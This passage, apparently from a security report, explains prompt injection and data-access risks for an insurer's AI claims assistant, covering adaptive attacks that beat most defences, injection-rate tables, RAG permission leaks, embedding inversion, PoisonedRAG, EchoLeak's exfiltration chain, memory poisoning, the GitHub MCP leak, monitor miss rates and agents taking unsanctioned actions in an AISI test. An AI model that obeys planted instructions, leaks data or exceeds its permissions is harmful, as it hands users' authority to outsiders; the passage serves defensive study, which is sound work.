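The rule is arguably too strict in another way, because it treats a model that follows one injection in a thousand like a model that follows them all. NCC Group, the security firm where Brauchler works, says there is no secure way to expose a model to untrusted data and still trust its output. That is a sensible assumption for payments, but an occasional failure may be tolerable in a summary that the handler reads next to the original email, so the failure rate matters.

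### Defences inside the model

Developers have tried to make these attacks succeed less often by rewording prompts, training models further, and adding filters. They train a model to rank instructions by giving it examples in which text from a less trusted source conflicts with the system prompt or the user's request, and rewarding it for following the more trusted source. Filters are usually smaller models, called classifiers, that read the outside text or the reply and block anything that looks like an attack.

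Many of these defences scored very well in their designers' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, pointed out that such tests typically use a fixed collection of old attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. They tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. In their automated attacks, a program proposed a text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve its next attempt. They got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Their results against prompt injection defences included these:

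| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

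Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The automated attacks that beat trained defences mostly imitated the style of a system prompt, which doesn't require forging a role marker. The texts that got past filters often looked like routine company rules, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

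Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 people. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

The test conditions favoured these attackers, who could use a lot of computing power. The automated attack on the filters also had access to how confident each filter was. A claimant who emails the insurer usually learns only whether the money arrives. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

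More training examples don't necessarily help agents resist prompt injection. Zorz (2026) reports research in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times in different words.

### Injection rates in 2026

AI companies now publish injection rates in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one in 35 injections placed in outside text therefore succeeded.

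Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which tested the model on 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan selected the attacks from public competitions because they had worked on several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
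|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

These were existing attacks, and results were much worse against an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 38 of the scenarios at least once. Anthropic's additional safeguard, which inspects tool results before the model acts on them, reduced the success rate to 13%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios.

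The figures for Fable 5.1 also include another model's mistakes. When a safety classifier detects possible hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the coding test, and every successful attack was on the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed none of the injections. This is encouraging, but the classifier may have kept the most effective attacks away from Fable 5.1.

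The type of task also affects how often attacks succeed. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, a similar attacker succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on office tasks worked against leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

A system that blocks every attack in a test may soon fail against a new one. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of the automatic safety checks in its programming tool, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His web page led the model through a series of reasonable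 steps to run his code, and never told it to do anything harmful. A filter for suspicious instructions would have found little, but the least-trusted-input rule would still have applied because the model had read a stranger's page.

### A low rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

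1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

If the insurer receives 500 malicious emails in a year and its assistant has a 0.1% chance of following each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. The number of honest emails doesn't change this.

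Real attempts aren't fully independent. For Opus 5, the formula predicts a 5.8% chance of success within 15 attempts, somewhat more than the 4.8% that Gray Swan measured. The gap was much larger in an Anthropic test from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The formula would predict 86% after only ten attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist nearly everything, so repeated attempts at a difficult one add little.

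Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the inboxes use the same model, the email may fail in all of them or succeed in many.

An attacker who repeatedly tests attacks on the insurer's own system may get caught. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right. But tests on a rented copy of the model would leave no trace in the insurer's logs, and the first email the insurer receives could be one that already worked on the copy.

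So far, few known attacks have caused serious harm. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a software security organisation, has again ranked prompt injection first on its list of risks to language model applications. The best-known cases include EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, without the user doing anything. The small number of incidents is only mildly reassuring, because companies are still giving their assistants more to do.

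David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The insurer can reasonably let the assistant draft replies that a handler checks before sending. But if the assistant reads a claimant's letter and can also approve the payment, the insurer should not rely on the model's own resistance to injection.

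## Retrieval and stored memory: who may read a text and who wrote it

The claimant's letter reaches the assistant's context window through a search of the insurer's 500,000 documents. The search software has to check whether the person asking may read each document. The insurer also has to consider who wrote each one, since a handler may be allowed to read a letter that contains a stranger's instructions.

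### From a document to an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation starts long before anybody asks a question:

1. An indexing program copies documents from the claims system, the personnel system and the shared drives.
2. It splits each copy into *chunks* of a few hundred tokens.
3. A model computes an *embedding* of each chunk, which is a list of numbers representing the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
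4. The program saves the chunks and embeddings in a *vector database*, which can find similar lists quickly.
5. When a handler asks a question, the software computes an embedding of the question and finds the chunks with the most similar embeddings, usually five or ten of them.
6. It adds those chunks to the context window.
7. The assistant's model writes an answer.

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers per text. If the software scales every list to length 1, a common measure of similarity between a question q and a chunk d is

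similarity(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + q₁₅₃₆d₁₅₃₆

A higher total means a closer match. The formula does not include who is asking, so a salesperson and a fraud investigator who type the same question get the same chunks unless other software checks their permissions.

The original systems had access lists that controlled who could read each document, but the pipeline can lose these lists in several ways. The indexing program has to read every document, so it logs in with an account that may open all of them. The claims system correctly lets this account in, but it isn't involved in later searches of the copies. Each chunk contains only text unless the program also copies its source document's access list.

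Even a copied access list can go out of date. If a manager moves a suspicious claim to the fraud team on Monday morning and the index updates overnight, claims handlers can still find the file through the assistant for the rest of the day. A claim with 50 documents of four chunks each has 200 copied lists to change. Deletion can also be delayed. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, describes databases that mark an embedding as deleted but keep it in the index. Until somebody rebuilds the index, an attacker who obtains it can still recover text from the embedding.

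Stored chunks stay separate, unlike text used to fine-tune a model's weights, so software can still check who may read each one. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put 300 invented documents from three customers into one system and had each customer's users ask about the others' documents. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden chunk. Permission checks reduced this to zero and added about 19 milliseconds to a process that took several seconds. The test was small, used the researchers' own software, and assumed that every document was labeled correctly.

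### Filtering before and after the search

The simplest way to add permissions is to search everything and then remove the chunks that the user may not read. Suppose a user may read a random 20% of the documents, and the software fetches the top ten chunks. On average, two remain after filtering. The chance that none remains is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In that case, the assistant has to answer without any documents, even if the store contains dozens of relevant ones that the user may read.

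| Share of documents the user may read | Average number of the top ten that survive | Chance that none survives | Chunks to fetch to get ten permitted ones on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 50 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 1,000 |

Fetching more chunks helps, but a user with access to 20% of the chunks whose search fetches 50 will still get fewer than ten permitted ones about 44% of the time. Real permissions also aren't spread randomly across search results. A handler mostly asks about her own claims, so she will be allowed to read more of her results, while a salesperson who asks about a fraud case may lose all of them.

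Arceo and Narsing tested this kind of filter on stores of different sizes, fetching five times as many chunks as they needed. The search found all of the five best permitted chunks in a store of 100, 10% of them in a store of 1,000, and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. No forbidden text got through, but an assistant with this search would be nearly useless.

Filtering afterwards is also riskier, because the database has already released the forbidden text and a bug in the filter can pass it on to the model. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which this method exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in filters that developers write into their own applications, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another customer's data. None leaked when the database itself did the filtering. (The 0.2% presumably depends on how many bugs the simulation included.)

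A filter can leak information even when it removes every forbidden result. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) studies PostgreSQL, a widely used database. For some queries, PostgreSQL finds the matching rows before it checks permissions, so a query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing. An attacker can use this delay to tell whether any hidden social security number lies in the lower half of the possible range, and then keep halving the range. Finding a nine-digit number takes about 30 queries, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

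Espiritu and Cash tried this on a table of a million invented patients, using the login of a doctor who could see only one clinic's patients. They recovered 99.99% of the numbers in two and a half hours. They then sorted the index by clinic and rewrote the permission rule so that the database could use that order, and the attack did no better than guessing. The attack used ordinary database queries rather than embedding searches, and someone who can only chat with an assistant has much less control over the queries it sends.

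A company can instead restrict the search itself, either by labelling each chunk with its permitted readers or by building a separate index for each group. In a shared index, the search still has to work its way past forbidden chunks. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate that the number of candidates it has to consider grows by a factor of

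λ = chunks in the index ÷ chunks in the index that the user may read

A user with 20% access therefore needs five times as many candidates, and a user with 1% access needs a hundred times as many.

Separate indexes avoid this work, but they duplicate every document that several groups may read. In tests reported in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), giving each role its own index took 27 times as much storage as a single shared one. HoneyBee duplicates only some of the documents, and it answered up to six times as fast as filtering a shared index while using 1.4 times the storage. The newer method of Han and colleagues was about 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee in tests where each user had one role. They still recommend filtering a shared index for users who may read most of the documents.

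The insurer can combine these methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also uses a claims department as its example, labels the chunks, adds a second filter after the search, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. At the insurer, the fraud files would go into an index that only the 60 investigators can search. The second filter could check each result against the claims system's current access list. Checking ten chunks takes little time and would catch the claim that was reassigned on Monday.

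Ordinary software should make these checks, rather than a language model. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which an AI filter judged whether a document suited a user's role. It scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) had models work out whether they were allowed to open a company's records, and they sometimes opened one before checking. With a checklist, they got 97.2% to 100% of these tasks right. But the checklist is in the context window, where an injection might override it. A prompt can't change a database's permission rule. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 injections against their database's rule, and all of them failed.

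### Permitted facts that combine

Even a perfect filter checks one document at a time, so it can miss what documents reveal in combination. Suppose a claims handler is allowed to read the fraud team's shared calendar, which lists a visit to 12 Mill Lane on Tuesday, and a claim file that gives 12 Mill Lane as the claimant's address. She could work out from these that the claimant is under investigation, which she should not know, but the assistant might tell her without being asked, in a routine summary of the claim.

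*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares this to an old problem with statistical databases, in which a series of harmless-looking queries can reveal a protected value. Database designers can add noise to the totals or track which queries each user has made, but these remedies are hard to apply to a model that reasons over free text. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that companies need enforceable rules about combinations of facts, though it doesn't propose a system to provide them.

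Writing a rule for each combination of documents is impractical, since 100,000 documents form about five billion pairs. The insurer can do better by limiting the assistant's search to the current claim and the general guidance, which keeps the calendar out of the context window.

Checking the finished answer is a weak substitute for controlling access to the documents. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter stopped all copying of 20-token passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

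### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can often turn a stolen embedding back into text, as a method called vec2text showed in 2023. Some companies keep embeddings in the belief that nobody can do this, since an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. In vec2text, one model produces a guess at the text from the embedding. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess and compares it with the stolen one, and a second model uses the difference to correct the guess. After several rounds, the best version recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

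In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the vec2text attack on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They tested the attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with up to five corrections each, and counted a result as exact even if it differed in capitalization or surrounding spaces.

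| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered exactly | General prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Most of the other reconstructions were close to the original in meaning, but these texts were about one sentence long, much shorter than a typical chunk. The health-related prompts also often began with stock phrases, which may have made them easier to guess. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a ready-made version of vec2text recovered almost nothing from real clinical notes, though an attacker could train a version on similar notes.

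Attackers also need less access than they used to. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method that requires no training or leaked examples, only the ability to send texts to the model that produced the embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked without access to that model. They translated unknown embeddings into a different model's format accurately enough to classify the documents and infer some facts about them. Adding random noise to stored embeddings is a common defence, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) reports promising results from an attack that learns to remove it.

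The embedding of a fraud file should therefore have the same access list, encryption and deletion date as the file itself.

### Customers who share a vector database

A company that sells assistants to many insurers may keep all their embeddings in one database. Labels and filters can separate these customers just as they separate departments. Some designers also want to hide the embeddings from whoever runs the database, so they transform each customer's embeddings with a secret key before storing them. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) analysed several such schemes.

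One scheme appends a block of extra numbers to each embedding. The block has length M, and different customers' blocks are at right angles to each other, so their products add up to zero. If s is the ordinary similarity between a question and a chunk, which lies between −1 and 1, the new totals are

- same customer: s + M², which is at least M² − 1
- different customers: s, which is at most 1

If M² is greater than 2, a customer's own chunks always rank above everyone else's. The software then rescales all the embeddings equally, which doesn't change the order. But the ranking doesn't remove other customers' chunks, so a customer with only six chunks would get four of somebody else's in a top-ten search unless the software also set a minimum score.

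The schemes kept customers' searches apart in the tests by Nouyep and colleagues, but they didn't keep the embeddings secret. An attacker who had a few hundred original embeddings and their transformed versions could learn to reverse the transformation, but would need help from the database's operator to get such pairs for another customer. Even without any pairs, an attacker could tell from the arrangement of the transformed embeddings which ones belonged together.

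### Planted documents

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that permission checks don't stop prompt injections planted in documents the user is allowed to read. A false statement in a planted document can be enough to produce a false answer, even if the document contains no instructions.

The best-known demonstration is *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou, Geng and colleagues. For each question they wanted a system to get wrong, they added five texts to a collection of millions. Each text supported the false answer and resembled the question closely enough for the search to find it. The systems gave that answer about 90% of the time. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to poison a model's training data, whereas five are enough here because the search picks out the few texts that best match the question. But the company can end the attack by deleting the planted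 texts, without retraining anything.

Defences have improved since then, but so have attacks. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that caught every attack in a test with fixed attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs. In another study, a version of PoisonedRAG that exploited knowledge of the system's inner workings got up to about 96% of its documents past the detectors. Some systems instead answer the question from each retrieved chunk separately and take the most common answer. If an attacker wrote three of ten chunks, the other seven can outvote them, but voting doesn't help when a search returns five chunks and the attacker wrote them all.

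Dehghantanha lists a company's own document store as one of the components that the whole system's security depends on. But claimants and garages add documents to the insurer's store every day, so in effect any member of the public can write to it.

The insurer can at least record who wrote each document and filter searches by author. When a handler asks which excess applies to windscreen claims, the software can search only the guidance written by the company. An ordinary access check on who may edit that guidance can then protect the answer. Filtering by author doesn't help when the handler asks what a claimant wants, because the answer must come from the claimant's letter.

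### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. It let an outsider exploit the employee's permission to read them. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attacker needed no account at the target company and only had to send an employee an email. A series of checks each approved one step, and the stolen data then left the company.

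The email entered the company as ordinary text, with no malicious attachment for a scanner to find. Its instructions read like a business request to a human recipient, and Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier let them through. The company had no rule limiting what an outside sender's text could make Copilot do.

The email then became part of the material Copilot could search. The permission check passed here too, because employees may read their own email. Nothing separated strangers' messages from the company's internal documents.

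Later, the employee asked Copilot about an internal matter. The search put the email into the context window together with confidential text, all of which she was entitled to read. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote an answer containing a link whose address included confidential details. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so nothing in the answer revealed its influence. No check restricted what Copilot could write after reading a stranger's text.

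Finally, the link had to send the data out. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed one way of writing them. Because the link pointed to an image, the employee's software tried to load it automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but it checked only the first destination, which was an approved Microsoft service. That service could fetch pages from other sites, so it passed the request, including the confidential details, to the attacker's server.

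The employee never had to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its account on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails strictly separate from internal documents in the prompt. They add that Microsoft's changes reportedly included an option to exclude outside messages in some situations. Excluding those messages would have stopped EchoLeak, but the insurer's assistant can't handle a claim without reading the claimant's letter alongside the claim file. The insurer can more easily block the attack's last step by displaying the assistant's answers as plain text, without images that load automatically.

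### Memory between sessions

Many agents also save notes, such as a user's preferences or the state of an unfinished task. The software adds the relevant notes to the context window in later sessions. This removes the protection of starting each conversation with an empty context window.

Suppose a garage falsely states on an invoice that the insurer has approved it for direct payment. The assistant summarises the case and saves a note that the garage "is approved for direct payment". A month later, another handler opens a different claim from the same garage. The assistant reads the note but not the invoice. The note appears to be the company's own record, although its only source is the garage. Under Brauchler's rule, the note should keep the invoice's low trust level, but the software can apply the rule only if it saved that level with the note.

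*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports an experiment on a simple form of memory, the summary that replaces earlier text when an agent's context window fills up during a long task. In the experiment, the earlier text included an attacker's request for a money transfer. When the software placed the summary where the user's request normally goes, the agent made the transfer in about half of the trials. When the software marked the same summary as tool output, the agent rarely made the transfer. The experiment covered only summaries within one task, but a note from an earlier session can gain authority in the same way if the software inserts it as the user's words.

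Memory can also go wrong without an attacker, if an agent records its own permissions incorrectly. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept a record of permission only if it cited a message from someone entitled to grant that permission. The filter removed most false records that came from people without that authority, but it missed some that cited the right person and misinterpreted the message, or that were no longer valid. In a selection of the cases it missed, agents took an unauthorised action in 58 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 when their memory was accurate.

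Notes need access lists as well. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes saving each note with a list of the people who were in the conversation, and using it later only if everyone present is on that list. For example, if an investigator discusses a suspect with the assistant, the assistant can't use the note in a later conversation that includes a claims handler unless the handler was also in the first one.

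These protections are still new. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, found that research on protecting stored memory from corruption was weak compared with research on attacks. In the meantime, the insurer can save the source and date of every note. If it later discovers that the garage's invoice was false, it can find and delete every note that came from that invoice.

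## Agents that act with a user's permissions

Once the insurer's assistant has tools, a false note or a planted instruction can lead to a payment.

### One tool call, step by step

A handler asks the assistant to deal with claim 4471, for the cracked windscreen. The model reads the claim file and the garage's invoice, and then:

1. The model writes a tool call with the name of the payment function, the claim number, the amount of $340 and the garage's account number.
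2. The surrounding software checks that the function exists and that the values have the right form.
3. It checks that the handler may approve a payment of this size on this claim.
4. It sends the request to the payment service with an access token, a digital credential that grants its holder stated permissions.
5. The payment service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers payments.
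6. The service makes the payment.

Now suppose that text in the invoice led the model to write a different account number. Every check gives the same result as before, because the handler is logged in, she may approve $340 on this claim, and the token is valid. The checks don't cover why the model wrote that account number. Comparing it with the garage's registered account would catch the change, but someone has to think of adding that payment rule. The logs may not help either. In a similar example, Chen and colleagues point out that the logs would record only a series of legitimate-looking tool calls.

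*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of four related open-source agent systems, including the popular OpenClaw. The systems mainly use a sender's identity to decide whether a message may reach the agent, and some reserve certain tools or resources for their owner. The researchers found no check that connects a tool call to the source of the text that caused it. OpenClaw's developers say they designed it for one trusted operator, which is reasonable for a personal assistant only if it doesn't read other people's messages.

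### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

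The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The customer didn't have permission to change the billing records, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite them.

| Hardy's compiler | The insurer's assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and the software that runs its tool calls |
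| The customer who typed the file name | The author of the invoice |
| The name BILL | The false account number |
| Permission to write in SYSX | The handler's permission to approve payments |
| The operating system's check | The payment service's check |
| Lost billing records | Money in the wrong account |

Hardy's customer ran the compiler himself and exploited one of the compiler's own permissions, whereas the handler who runs the assistant is honest and an outsider exploits her permissions. Hardy mentions this danger too, noting that anyone who runs a program lends it their authority, which is how a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) works.

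Hardy blamed the accident on the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Checking for the name BILL would not have been enough, because SYSX contained other sensitive files and might get more. Tymshare added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using. But some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority, including kinds that did not concern files.

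Even this partial fix is hard to apply to an agent. The compiler received the file name in a known place, and its programmers could find each line of code that wrote to a file. An agent receives requests as free text from many authors, and the model chooses each action while it runs. The code has no separate lines for payments requested by the handler and payments prompted by text in the invoice, so programmers have nowhere to specify whose authority applies.

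Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would have handed the compiler a capability for his own output file, and typing the name BILL would have had no effect. Similarly, when the insurer's handler opens claim 4471, the software can give the assistant a reference that allows payment only to the garage registered for that claim. Text in an invoice can't create a reference to another account, though it can still lead the model to pay an inflated bill.

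Another option is to tell the model who wrote each text and what the user may do, and let it decide whether to act. Siu and colleagues tested this on ten leading models in spring 2026, using 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair had the same request and document, but the author's status or the user's permissions differed, making the action right in one and wrong in the other. Without that information, the models got both scenarios right in 5.8% of pairs, essentially by chance. With it, they did so in 49%. A gate that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised this only to 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the legitimate requests.

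Siu and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should make these decisions. It can easily check what the user is permitted to do, but they note that no access list can show which document caused a call.

### The GitHub demonstration

On 26 May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed how text that an outsider posts publicly on GitHub could lead an agent to disclose private data. GitHub is a website where programmers store code in *repositories*, which can be public or private. Agents can use GitHub through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

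In the demonstration described in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the agent could use everything in the user's account, including private repositories. An outsider could only post a bug report on the user's public repository, as anyone on GitHub can. The user asked the agent to look at the open bug reports. The agent read the outsider's report, opened private repositories and published some of their contents in the public one. These included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. (Invariant Labs had set up the repositories for the test.)

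The user had permission to read the private repositories and publish in the public one, and the agent did both through the user's account. Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub couldn't solve the problem by fixing the code. By default, the application required the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

Invariant Labs proposes letting an agent use only one repository per session. This would have stopped the disclosure, since the agent had already opened the public repository, but it would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and other credentials. This scanning covers a common kind of leak, but not leaks of other private information, such as salaries.

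### The trust-authorization argument

Are cases like this a sign of careless setup, or of something wrong with permissions in general? *Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues for the second view:

1. A system gives an agent its permissions at login, and they then stay fixed.
2. How far the agent can be trusted changes with what it reads.
3. No general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will ever break its rules.
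4. Checking each step as it comes doesn't solve this, because a harmless step can prepare a harmful one, and predicting the later steps is the same problem again.
5. Permissions should therefore rise and fall with trust while the agent runs.

The first premise is true of many products but not of zero trust, which checks every request. But those checks mostly concern the login, the device and the resource, so the handler's laptop can pass them while her assistant reads a malicious invoice. The injection tests support the second premise, which is the idea behind Brauchler's least-trusted-input rule.

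The third premise rests on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A checker that correctly classified every agent as safe or unsafe could be used to do this. For any program M and input w, somebody could build an agent that ignores all outside text, runs M on w, and deletes every file if and only if M stops. The agent would be unsafe exactly when M stops, so the checker's answer would show whether M stops. Since Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, no such checker can exist.

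The proof is sound, but it also applies to ordinary software, and companies run payroll programs without a method for checking every possible program. It also doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. For example, if the insurer's assistant has no tool that can delete files, it can't delete any through its tools, whatever the model writes.

The fourth step is the weakest. The paper's example is an agent that lists the files on a computer and later deletes them. A monitor can allow the listing and block the deletion when the agent requests it. If every action has to go through the monitor, and the monitor blocks each forbidden one, then the agent never takes a forbidden action, and nobody has to predict what it will do.

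Somebody has to specify which actions are forbidden, and this often depends on an action's purpose. In the paper's example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to look for password reset links. A monitor can detect that the agent is opening an email but not why.

Knowing an agent's earlier steps can help detect violations that aren't visible in a single request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The request looks fine on its own because the auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into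 each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A monitor can also try to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the riskier actions of the company's programming agent. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where an injection would appear. It let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

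The paper's own proposal is to allow an action only if

trust ÷ risk ≥ threshold

In one example, text hidden in a web advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. The paper scores trust at 0.027 and risk at 1. The ratio of trust to risk is far below the threshold of 1.5, so the system asks the user to confirm. But trust is a product of scores no higher than 1, so even a transfer the user typed in herself could reach a ratio of only 1, and the system would ask about that too. The scores are also rough judgments, not measurements. The general idea is sensible, but for payments this formula means asking the user every time.

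### Least privilege for open-ended tasks

A company can limit the harm by giving an agent fewer permissions, even without knowing the agent's purpose. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege*, every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that programming agents instead routinely start with all of their user's access to files, credentials and the network.

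Excess permissions can cause trouble even without an attacker. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, such as trying to add malicious code to a public project. The test environment gave them more access than the task required, and they took these actions without breaking out of it.

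Suppose the handler may approve payments of up to $500 on each of 300 open claims. An agent with all her permissions could pay out $150,000. An agent permitted to pay only claim 4471 could pay out at most $500. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, argues for permissions this specific. It notes that current systems typically let an agent make transfers in general, even when the user's task implies only one specific transfer, for example $100 to Bob.

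The assistant's permissions are hard to set in advance because nobody knows yet what the handler's request to "deal with this claim" will involve. The assistant may need to email the garage or look up an older claim for the same car. It can't finish the task if its permissions are too narrow, but if they cover every eventuality, an attacker can use all of them through a prompt injection.

Models aren't yet good at working out which permissions a task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* gave models 120 programming tasks and asked which files each task would need to read, change or run. According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the models frequently left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of tool choice in which 6 of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than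 they needed in over 30% of scenarios.

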